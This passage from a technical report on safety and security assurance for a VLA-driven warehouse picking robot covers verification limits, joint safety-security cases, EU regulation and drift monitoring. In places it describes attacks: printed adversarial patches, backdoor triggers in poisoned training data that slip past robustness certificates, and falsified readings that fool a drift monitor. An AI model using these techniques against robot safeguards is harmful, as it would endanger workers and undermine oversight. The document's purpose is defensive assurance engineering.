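Reachability analysis works out every state that a machine could get into. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes the loop between a robot and its camera as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

where s is the state, such as positions and speeds, P is the camera, C is the controller and f is the physics. The analyst starts with a whole set of states, calculates bounds on all the images the camera could produce from them, then on all the commands, then on all the next states, and repeats. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the proof covers every starting state in the set. The bounds are always somewhat too wide and the excess accumulates, so the analysis may fail to decide about a system that is in fact safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods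 often suffered badly from this.

No formula gives the image a real camera would produce in each state, so analysts replace the camera with a small learned model that generates the images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analysed a car that uses 32-by-32-pixel images to brake for an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

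| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the crashes are probably unavoidable, because even at its maximum braking of about 7.9 metres per second squared, the car can't stop in time from nearly a third of the starting states. An earlier method left 38 per cent of the grey version undecided, so this is progress.

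Larger networks are much harder to verify. In about ten GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells for a network with 98,000 parameters and no attention, the mechanism that VLA models rely on. It proved 55 cells for an attention network of similar size and 10 for one with 1.73 million parameters. OpenVLA has about 4,000 times as many parameters as that largest network, and each of its images has 49 times as many pixels.

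The guarantee also holds only for the learned camera model, which varies the lighting and weather but doesn't generate printed cards. The proof therefore doesn't cover how the controller responds to a printed card.

Proofs about a single decision can handle larger networks. The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) range from networks with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Entrants attempted networks of these sizes but did not necessarily prove results for all of them. The benchmark for vision transformers, the type of encoder in OpenVLA, used networks of about 70,000 parameters that classify roughly 60 per cent of clean images correctly.

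The proof tools can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and gives 10 for a correct one, and one benchmark contains hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools. Rounding is another source of error, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers run the network with rounded numbers. An assessor would have to examine the tool as well as the proof.

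*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another limit, that the properties verifiers can currently check express little. For the can, a verifier would need a formula for "images that contain a can", and nobody has one. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) avoids both problems by splitting the policy. A large module compresses the images and the instruction into a few numbers. A small module combines these with readings such as laser distances and chooses the action, and analysts verify only the small module. If the proof covers every value of those few numbers, it holds whatever an attacker does to the large module. But it can only express constraints that the distance sensor can measure, so it can't cover any that depend on recognising a can.

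### The form of the claim

A robustness result can enter a safety case as a conditional claim that, for every change in a set S, the motion stays within B. For the picking cell, a claim based on masks could read as follows.

*With the weights that the supplier signed on 1 December, and for any change confined to one square of 38 by 38 pixels in each camera image, every motion the arm executes keeps the gripper at least 10 centimetres from any spray can. If a motion fails the check, the arm stops.*

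The builder has to justify S by identifying what physically limits the attacker in the threat model. If the camera over the bins covers 1.2 by 0.9 metres and the cell shrinks its image to 224 by 224 pixels, the square corresponds to about 20 by 15 centimetres. A visitor's postcard fits inside that area, but a sheet of A4 or two postcards at opposite ends of the bin do not. The builder therefore also has to explain why nobody can leave those there, or add a check that detects them.

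The certified radius from smoothing is harder to justify in this way, because an intruder with access to the camera's cable can change pixels by any amount. Nobody in the warehouse watches the images, so the intruder has no reason to keep the changes small.

B needs its own evidence because certificates usually show that the output is stable, not that it is right. If a model reaches for a can it should avoid in 99 per cent of noisy runs, smoothing will certify that motion with a radius of 0.58. The builder therefore has to show, probably by testing, that the model avoids cans when no patch is present, including when masks hide parts of the scene.

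A certificate over S can miss a backdoor. The proof holds only for the original weights, so the signature check in C-3 has to detect swapped ones. If an attacker poisoned the training data, a trigger small enough to fit inside S would probably make certification fail. But the trigger can be a large object, or an arm position that leaves no mark in the image. S doesn't contain such a trigger, so the certificate remains true even though the trigger still makes the arm do what the attacker planned.

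Instruction attacks have no natural S. Two images can be similar enough that the robot should move the same way for both, but "put it left of the tray" and "put it right of the tray" differ by one word and should produce different motions. When an attacker types a valid but dangerous instruction, a model that obeys it is working correctly. The fixed list in C-2, with a test of every entry, protects against these attacks better than a certificate could.

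### Credit towards a SIL or PL

ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 have no rule for converting an attack success rate or a certified radius into a grade. The VLA model also can't get a SIL under the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, however strong its robustness evidence, because the draft excludes class III software. A small verified network might qualify as class II, which also requires ISO/IEC TS 22440.

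The aviation industry is interested in such proofs but hasn't settled their value. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark to the verification competition, calls robustness assessment a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions, as certification authorities will require. The networks in its benchmark estimate the remaining life of aircraft components and have at most 262,000 parameters.

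Statistical certificates would also need far higher confidence than researchers normally use. At 99.9 per cent, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong, and the picking cell makes 18,000 decisions an hour. Keeping wrong certificates below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, allows only about 6 per 100 billion decisions. Confirming pA = 0.99 at that confidence takes about 2,350 agreeing runs for every decision, or nearly eight minutes at the cell's speed, and the resulting radius is still 0.58.

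The builder can use adversarial tests to choose between suppliers and to decide which attacks need a separate safeguard, without claiming any risk reduction from the model. For the can, a force sensor in the gripper would be easier to defend. The gripper could close gently at first and measure how far the jaws move as the force rises. Because a can yields and a casting doesn't, the safety controller would allow full force only on something rigid. A sticker wouldn't change the can's stiffness, and the builder can calculate a PFH for the sensor.

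## Joining the safety and security arguments and keeping them valid

The builder of the picking cell can calculate how often the stop function will fail through wear, and can show by testing that a stolen laptop alone won't change the scanner's zones. Safety engineers usually do the calculation and security engineers do the testing, and either group can undermine the other's work without noticing. For example, a stricter check on messages can slow a stop, and a backup controller gives an intruder another device to attack. So the safety case needs an argument that covers both kinds of evidence, and someone has to notice when part of that argument stops being true.

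### A single case for both

The simplest plan is to write one case that gives safety and security equal rank. A group at McMaster University did this in 2018 for software updates that cars download wirelessly. Their case drew on the car industry's standards for functional safety (ISO 26262) and cybersecurity (SAE J3061). It helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for protecting such updates.

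The group later came to doubt the plan. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues explain that malicious acts can bypass the barriers a safety design puts between a hazard and an accident. They decided to start from the safety argument and look for places where an attacker could break it. Johnson (2020), in the University of York doctoral thesis *Assuring Safety and Security*, raises the more practical objection that a single argument is hard to coordinate because safety and security teams have different goals, argue in different ways, accept different amounts of risk and often start work months apart.

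### A safety case amended for malicious intent

Bandur and colleagues tried their new approach on a fast-food coffee cup, which they chose because it contains no software. The cup's safety case includes an assumption that the cup contains no toxic material and a claim that people store cups safely before use. The researchers went through the case from the top down and marked whatever a malicious person could make false. They marked the assumption about toxic material and all four claims about storage.

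For storage, the original case relied on protection from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, on instructions printed on the packages, and on a weekly check. The researchers first added separate security claims about restricted access, protection against tampering and staff vetting. These partly repeated the safety claims and made conflicts harder to spot, so the researchers rewrote the claims to cover both safety and security. In the new version, at least two people check for damage and tampering every week and sign a record that nobody can alter.

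In the picking cell, the builder might have claimed that the scanner's zones are correct because an inspector measures them once a year. A yearly check is enough if the settings change only by mistake, but the dismissed technician can change them the day after the inspection. The builder would rewrite the claim to state that nobody can change the zones alone and that two people compare them with the signed record every week.

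The method can only mark claims and assumptions that are already in the safety case. If the case doesn't mention spray cans, for example, the method has nothing to mark for an attack that makes the arm crush one. Bandur and colleagues say that the method isn't a full security analysis, and that it doesn't apply to parts of a case that only document a safety process, such as the hazard analysis. They suggest supporting any claim of completeness with a separate claim that independent experts looked for further hazards and found none.

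They also argue that protection against accidents is not enough. A lid can be strong enough to survive a knock, but somebody can deliberately weaken it in a way the customer doesn't see.

### Security-informed safety and the perimeter

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, discussed how security might affect an existing structured safety case and outlined a method for assessing the security risks. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, in a later paper also titled *Security-Informed Safety*, used claims, arguments and evidence to bring security into the safety demonstration of a smart device. They considered a safety demonstration that ignores security incomplete and unconvincing. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, notes that there was plenty of guidance on principles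 but little on how to structure a joint safety and security argument, and offers a framework for one.

IEC TR 63069, a technical report on industrial control, instead recommends a security perimeter within which engineers carry out the safety analysis, according to Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*. In the picking cell, the perimeter would enclose the scanner, the safety controller and the power cut-off. Security engineers would keep attackers out, so safety engineers could do their calculations assuming there is no attack.

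This division of labour is attractive because the calculation inside the perimeter doesn't need to change. But the PFH is then valid only while the perimeter holds, so the safety engineers must be told about any breach. The security engineers also need to know the safety engineers' timing limits before they add anything inside the perimeter. The perimeter doesn't protect the VLA model from the printed card, which reaches the model through the camera.

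### Separate cases with planned exchanges

Johnson and Tim Kelly, also at York, proposed the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), in which the safety and security teams keep their own methods and cases but meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange what each needs from the other. The framework has a technical risk model for linking the two sets of results and a socio-technical model for assessing whether the people and organisations involved can be relied on to do so.

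The technical part has five steps:

1. The teams agree on goals, terms and synchronisation points. They may define a word such as "likelihood" differently, as long as both know it.
2. Each team plans its own analysis.
3. Each team writes its own argument.
4. The teams link their results, for example by connecting an attack in one analysis to the fault it would cause in the other.
5. They update the links whenever something changes.

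Teams can use the links to find what Johnson calls interaction risks, which arise when safety work affects security or security work affects safety, as when a firewall blocks a "stop" message. In the joint argument, the teams then claim that they have dealt with each of these risks, and they refer to the separate safety and security cases for the rest.

Johnson demonstrated the steps on an insulin pump, using analyses that other people had already published. One branch of the safety team's fault tree ends in somebody maliciously issuing commands to the pump. Johnson linked this to the same event in an attack tree, where the defender had relied on restricting physical access to the pump's wired connection. In October 2016, a security company disclosed that a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping, sent its radio messages unencrypted, paired weakly with its remote control and had no protection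 against replayed messages. Because the trees are linked, an analyst who adds these flaws to the attack tree can trace them up through the fault tree and see that the claim that the pump won't deliver too much insulin no longer holds.

The example clearly shows how to trace a reported flaw to the claim it affects. But the example doesn't test whether the method would have found the flaws, because they were already public when Johnson used them.

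A later study of a hospital infusion pump comes closest to a learned policy. The pump was to use AI for decision support and error checking. Johnson and two student interns held two workshops in 2019, and one intern traced four attack paths. All four ended with the patient getting the wrong treatment, and one began with somebody corrupting the training data. One hazard was a forced handover, in which a nurse suddenly has to take over from the machine. The intern didn't follow the framework strictly, nobody connected the paths to claims in a joint argument, and the full results are confidential. *Rise of the Robots* (Johnson, 2021) adds that machine learning also exposes such a pump to new kinds of spoofing and to attackers who learn about the model by querying it.

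The socio-technical model is a set of questions about things like responsibility, competence and communication. Johnson used them to compare the safety and security guidance of Britain's nuclear regulator, then discussed the gaps with 12 of its inspectors. The inspectors could usually name the person responsible for a safety case, but the person who had to carry out a security plan was often not the one who wrote it. Most inspectors liked the framework, but some worried that it would add work to small projects and that it depended on how well people communicate.

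### How far anyone has tested these methods

| Approach | What the researchers tried it on | Result | Was there a learned policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged case (McMaster group) | Software updates for cars | Found a flaw in an implementation of Uptane | No |
| Amended safety case (Bandur and colleagues) | A coffee cup | A worked example | No |
| Security-informed safety (Bloomfield and colleagues) | A smart device | A safety demonstration that includes security | No |
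| Separate cases with exchanges (Johnson) | Insulin pump, hospital infusion pump, rail signalling, nuclear guidance | Worked examples and workshops | An AI-assisted pump, with one attack path through training data |

Only the first row includes a flaw that the researchers didn't already know about. Nobody has tried two of these approaches on the same system and compared what each missed. Johnson, who developed SSAF, compared it with seven alternatives and found it the most complete, but relied on published descriptions of the methods. Johnson also coded 611 public comments on a British code of practice for safety and cybersecurity, and found that SSAF's categories fitted people's concerns. The thesis doesn't include a trial on a full-scale project.

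Robots have had even less attention. Gleirscher and colleagues analysed a welding cell in which a robot hands parts to an operator. They listed what could go wrong and how the robot should stop and resume, much as the picking cell's builder did. They discussed security only in general terms and didn't analyse the cell's safety and security together. In 2020 they knew of no published research specifically on the security of collaborative robots. They mentioned inputs crafted to fool machine learning only briefly, as one of many open challenges.

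So the builder can't choose a method by its track record. For a small cell, starting from the existing safety case takes the least work. The planned exchanges are useful wherever a change on the safety or security side can affect the other.

### A check that slows the stop

Suppose somebody could connect a device to the cable between the scanner and the safety controller, record the messages sent while the cell is empty, and replay them when a worker walks in. To prevent this, the security engineer adds a cryptographic code and a sequence number to each message, and the controller rejects any message with the wrong code or an old number.

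Computing and checking the code takes 10 milliseconds. The builder also has to decide how the controller responds to a bad message, which could come from an attacker or from electrical noise in the motors. The scanner sends 25 messages a second, or 90,000 an hour. If noise spoils one in 100,000, a controller that stops the arm at the first bad message will cause nearly one false stop an hour. If it waits for two in a row, noise will stop the arm about once in 13 years of continuous running, as long as the errors are independent. But each bad message the controller tolerates adds 40 milliseconds to the reaction time.

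With the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and the arm speed of 1.0 metres per second used earlier, each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the protective distance, which was 1.09 metres without the check.

| The controller stops the arm at | Extra reaction time | Protective distance | False stops from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bad message | 10 ms | 1.12 m | Nearly one an hour |
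| The second in a row | 50 ms | 1.22 m | One in 13 years |
| The fourth in a row | 130 ms | 1.43 m | Practically none |

The middle row is the best choice. Waiting for more than two bad messages takes up more floor space and barely helps with noise. It doesn't help against an attacker, because someone who can spoil one message can spoil them all. The distance has to allow for the extra 40 milliseconds even though noise will rarely cause them, because an attacker can choose to spoil the message that first reports a person.

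If the security engineer made this change without telling anyone, the zone would still end at 1.09 metres. The arm would stop 13 centimetres closer to the person than planned, using up most of the 20-centimetre margin for measurement errors and reaching hands. The PFH calculation wouldn't reveal this, because no part has become less reliable. Johnson's questions for synchronisation points include one about timing assumptions, and asking that question before installation would have caught the problem.

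Some conflicts between safety and security can be resolved without calculation. A sensible rule for the picking cell is that anybody may stop the arm but only an authenticated person may restart it or change its settings, so the emergency stop never requires a password. The rule works as long as stopping is safe, which depends on the machine. According to University of York guidance on a vehicle with machine-learned parts, an attacker could trigger the vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a road junction. In the picking cell, stopping is safe except when the gripper has trapped a hand.

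Gleirscher and colleagues list other conflicts that a robot cell could face. Access control may block data needed to keep the machine safe. Recording every event for a later investigation can slow critical functions or lock them up. A response to an intrusion can also do more harm than the intrusion. Johnson's framework helps teams find such conflicts but gives no method for settling them. Many of the 611 comments on the code of practice were requests for such guidance, including on whether safety should always come first.

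### A joint argument for the picking cell

The fragment below covers one hazard, the arm striking a person. The trapped hand and the burst can would need branches of their own.

**Top claim.** *While the cell picks parts in this warehouse, the arm stops before it can strike a person, despite faults in its parts and despite anything that the attackers in the threat model of 1 December 2026 can do.*

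That threat model covers a visitor who can leave objects in the bins, an intruder who controls the VLA model's computer and the whole plant network, a former technician who has the engineering laptop and a valid password, and someone who can reach the scanner's cable. It excludes anyone who opens the safety controller's cabinet and anyone who has both the password and the supervisor's key.

| | Claim | Evidence | What ends it |
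|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | The protective distance of 1.22 m is enough for any motion at up to 1.0 m/s | Calculation; measured reaction and braking times | A slower reaction, longer braking or a heavier load |
| F2 | Worn and defective parts disable the stop function less than once in a million hours | PFH calculation: 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | Different parts, or parts past their rated life |
| F3 | The developers controlled design and software errors as PL d requires | Development records, reviews and tests | New firmware, or a newly found bug |
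| A1 | If an intruder controls the model's computer and the plant network, the stop function still works | Wiring inspection; a test team that started on that computer and found no route | A new connection to the safety controller |
| A2 | If a former technician has the laptop and password but no key, the zones and speed limits don't change | Attempts to load new settings without the key | A lost key, or a way around the key switch |
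| A3 | If somebody alters, replays or holds back messages on the scanner's cable, the arm stops within the time used in F1 | Tests with bad, repeated and missing messages | A leaked cryptographic key, or a flaw in the checking software |
| A4 | If somebody leaves an object in a bin, the arm doesn't restart until a person outside the zone confirms that it is clear | Tests with a worker reaching in and removing a card | A changed restart setting |

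The attack claims are conditional, so they cannot be added to the 6 × 10⁻⁷ in F2. The top claim therefore combines a frequency for worn parts with a list of attacks that the cell resists.

Both branches depend on four assumptions that a safety team or a security team working alone could easily miss.

1. *The timing in F1 includes every security measure.* The figure of 1.22 metres already allows for the message check.
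2. *The stop function runs with the settings that the builder assessed.* If the technician shrinks the zones, F2 remains correct about worn parts but no longer helps the worker. F1, F2 and A4 all depend on A2.
3. *A broken security measure reveals itself.* Suppose the chip that checks the codes fails and starts to accept every message. The arm still stops normally for people, so an ordinary safety test finds nothing wrong, but A3 is now false. The controller therefore has to test the check with a deliberately bad code at the start of every shift.
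4. *An attacker can't make use of a fault.* The stop function has two channels, so that one can fail while the other still works. The status screen reports the failure, and an intruder on the plant network can read the screen and strike before the repair. The arm therefore has to stop as soon as the controller detects a failed channel, and stay stopped until somebody fixes it.

Gleirscher and colleagues give the general reason for the fourth assumption, which is that an attacker may be able to compromise a degraded system in ways that wouldn't work on a healthy one.

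The evidence for A1 is the weakest in the table, because another test team might find a route that the first one missed. Bandur and colleagues recommend supporting such claims with the result, the suitability of the method, and the competence of the people who applied it. For A1, that means recording how long the team worked, which tools it had (including AI models), and whether it had broken into similar controllers before.

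### A disclosed flaw, a retrained policy and a patch

The builder can use the last column of the table to respond to newly published vulnerabilities. Suppose a researcher publishes a way to bypass the safety controller's login that works for anyone who can plug a device into its service port. The PFH doesn't change, and A1 still holds because the controller isn't on a network. A2 depends on how the key switch works. If the switch physically disconnects the memory that holds the settings, the flaw doesn't matter much. If the firmware only reads the key's position and refuses changes when it is turned off, a flaw in the firmware might let the technician bypass that check too. The builder should find out how the switch works before any such flaw is published.

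Often no patch exists on the day a vulnerability is disclosed, and Gleirscher and colleagues observe that few companies are equipped to judge quickly what to do then. The picking cell's case can include a fallback that the builder has already assessed, so that the warehouse can switch to it the same day. For example, the builder could lock the service port behind a steel plate, run the arm at the same speed as before and have two people compare the zones every shift.

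A retrained policy has less effect, because no claim in the fragment is about the VLA model's weights. But new weights can change facts that the case relies on. If the new model can grasp castings that the old one always dropped, the arm may carry heavier loads than it did in the braking tests, and F1 needs another measurement unless something else limits the load. Claims about the model itself, such as the claim that its gripper stays clear of spray cans, lapse with every update. With an update every three weeks, somebody would have to renew them 17 times a year.

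A patch for the safety controller is harder to handle than either. It closes the login flaw, but it also changes the software behind F3 and may change the reaction time behind F1. Gleirscher and colleagues add that a vendor may supply a patch only as a finished program, without the documents an assessor needs. If the manufacturer takes six weeks to reassess the patched firmware, during that time the warehouse can run either old firmware with a known flaw or new firmware that nobody has assessed for PL d.

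Whether to patch immediately or wait depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw. A flaw that an attacker can use over a network is urgent, and in the picking cell no such attack should be able to reach the safety controller. A flaw that requires somebody to stand at the cabinet can usually wait, with the fallback in place. The builder should try the patch on a spare controller before installing it, then measure the stopping time on the real cell before workers go back in.

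| Event | Claims to check | Claims that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Published way past the controller's login | A2, then F1, F2 and A4 if A2 falls | F3 for accidental errors; A1; A3 if the same flaw doesn't reach the message check |
| New weights for the VLA model | F1, if the loads change | F2, F3 and A1 to A4 |
| New firmware for the safety controller | F1, F3 and A1 to A4 | F2, if the hardware and its self-tests are the same |

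A warehouse also needs a named person who can decide to stop the cell when a claim lapses. Many of the people whose views Johnson collected said nobody had settled who is accountable when a security flaw leads to an injury. Johnson's 2021 list of open questions also includes when a change should trigger a meeting between the teams. The last column of the argument could serve as that trigger in the picking cell.

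### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law now makes part of this maintenance compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements, including robots, and places its main duties on manufacturers. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027 (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026, *Certifying Ghosts*).

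| Duty | What it would mean for the picking cell |
|---|---|
| Assess the product's cybersecurity risks and keep the assessment up to date during a support period | The supplier decides how long it will support the model's computer and software, and plans for that time |
| Sell no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, in light of the risk assessment | The safety controller can't ship with a factory password printed in its manual |
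| Keep a list of the software components | The supplier can tell within minutes whether a newly disclosed flaw in a library affects the cell |
| Fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute updates securely | The supplier signs new firmware and new weights |
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities, on a schedule of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days | The supplier needs somebody on call who can recognise an attack |

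The duty to fix flaws without delay conflicts with the six-week reassessment. A robot maker that ships a patch in two days may leave the owner with an unassessed stop function, but if it waits for the assessor, it may have trouble showing that it acted without delay. Makers could reduce the conflict by keeping parts that need frequent patches, such as the network software, out of the safety controller.

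The Act regulates processes, so a compliant product can still have flaws. The manufacturer assesses conformity when it puts the product on the market and must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. A newly published attack on an unchanged robot doesn't count as one. Mayoral-Vilches leaves open whether the Act's duties cover attacks on AI systems, such as hostile instructions to a model, so it is uncertain whether the maker of a VLA model would have to treat a printed patch that successfully attacks the model as a vulnerability.

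### Whether certificates can keep up with AI-driven attacks

Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Act will be out of date before it fully applies. The author works at Alias Robotics, which sells a security product for robots, and the paper tests that product and recommends the kind of defence it provides. The argument still deserves attention, and much of the evidence comes from other sources.

According to Mayoral-Vilches, the Act rests on four unstated assumptions: finding flaws takes scarce experts, a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale, attacks are rare enough to stand out, and fixes arrive before attackers strike. Flaw-finding AI tools weaken the first assumption, but manufacturers can adapt by choosing carefully which flaws to fix first. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the other three have failed. A robot can pass every check and receive an accurate certificate,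 but a week later an AI tool may find a flaw in it for about a hundred dollars, and the certificate then no longer describes the risk.

The main evidence is the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. The median in a public collection of 3,549 exploited flaws fell from 771 days for 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. The European Union's database of exploited flaws shows a similar drop, but Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that this is weak confirmation because 99.8 per cent of its records also appear in the American catalogue.

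These figures include only flaws that somebody exploited, which are fewer than one in a hundred. Most of the fall happened by 2023, before AI agents that could hack were in general use, so AI didn't cause it. But AI has made hacking much cheaper since then, as the AI Security Institute's tests in late 2026 showed, and attackers seem unlikely to slow down again. A six-week reassessment of the safety controller would be far too slow for any flaw that attackers want to use and can reach.

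Mayoral-Vilches proposes that a certificate should attest to continuous defence by AI agents that keep attacking the product to find new flaws and respond to intrusions. The paper reports tests on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and a robotic lawn mower from Hookii. Without the defence, an attacking AI agent achieved 79 per cent of its objectives on the humanoid and 75 per cent on the mower. With it, these figures fell to 14 and 8 per cent, and the attacker never gained control of a safety-critical function. The company that makes the defence ran the evaluations itself, and the paper describes the defender's response times as illustrative. An independent test with attackers who have studied the defence would be more convincing.

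A defending agent on the VLA model's computer could be worth having. But Mayoral-Vilches notes that the agent can itself be attacked, and in the picking cell its software would also change constantly. The builder should therefore treat it like the VLA model, keeping it outside the safety zone and giving it no credit in the argument.

Some claims in the picking cell's argument would weaken faster than others. F2 is unaffected by AI, and A1 rests on missing cables and a one-way signal, which hacking skill doesn't defeat. A3 rests on checking software in which nobody has found a flaw yet, and the evidence for it weakens each time a stronger model comes out. The argument against one-time certificates is therefore strong for claims like A3 and much weaker for claims about physical separation. The builder should have somebody attack the software behind A3 every few months with the best tools available.

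### Measuring drift from the certified state

A case can also lapse slowly, with no announcement that anyone could react to. Workers start to walk through the cell on their way to lunch, a new lamp changes the camera images, and the model's behaviour shifts with every update. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs, propose to monitor such changes continuously. They treat the conditions of certification as a region B, which contains all the states of the system and its surroundings that the certification covered. If S(t) is the state at time t, compliance depends on the distance

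Δ(t) = inf { ‖S(t) − b‖ : b in B }

Δ is the distance from the present state to the nearest certified one. It is zero inside the certified region, and the operator sets in advance the largest value it will tolerate. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can calculate Δ as a single number, so operators have to track proxies for the model's behaviour, cognitive abilities, work performance and environment.

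The right response depends on whether the robot's behaviour or its environment has changed. If the behaviour has drifted, the operator restricts what the robot may do and tests it again. If the environment has changed, restricting the robot does not solve the problem, because the certificate no longer describes the conditions it works in. The operator then has to certify the robot for the new conditions. A new lunchtime route through the picking cell is an environmental change because it alters how often people come near the arm.

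For retraining, Eide and Holt borrow from the US medical device regulator, which can approve a range of future changes in advance. The picking cell's supplier could agree with the builder that new weights need no fresh review as long as the parts, loads and speeds stay within stated limits. They also distinguish withdrawing a robot's permission to work from stopping it. A robot halfway through lifting a patient should first finish moving to a safe position and ask a person to take over. It should cut the power at once only if it has hit somebody or broken a similar hard limit.

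The proposal has had no empirical test, which Eide and Holt call its most important gap. It also handles attackers poorly. With a poisoned model, Δ stays at zero until the trigger appears. When somebody publishes a flaw in the safety controller, Δ also stays at zero because nothing in the cell has changed, although A2 may no longer hold. To catch that, the builder needs to separately monitor new flaws and what attackers can do.

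The monitor can also be attacked. Eide and Holt warn that an attacker who falsifies its readings could force dangerous stops or hide real drift. They base a robot's permissions on its worst confirmed behaviour, and ignore a single bad reading until it recurs or somebody verifies it. This protects against a faulty sensor, but an attacker can get a false reading accepted by sending it twice.

Eide and Holt leave open whether withdrawing permission is a safety function that needs a SIL or PL. For the picking cell, the answer depends on whether the safety case relies on the monitor to keep people safe. If it does, a monitor failure raises the risk of injury, so the builder has to specify the monitor, calculate its PFH and protect its inputs as carefully as the scanner's. If the stop function is sufficient without the monitor, the monitor can remain ordinary software that alerts someone when the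 case needs review.
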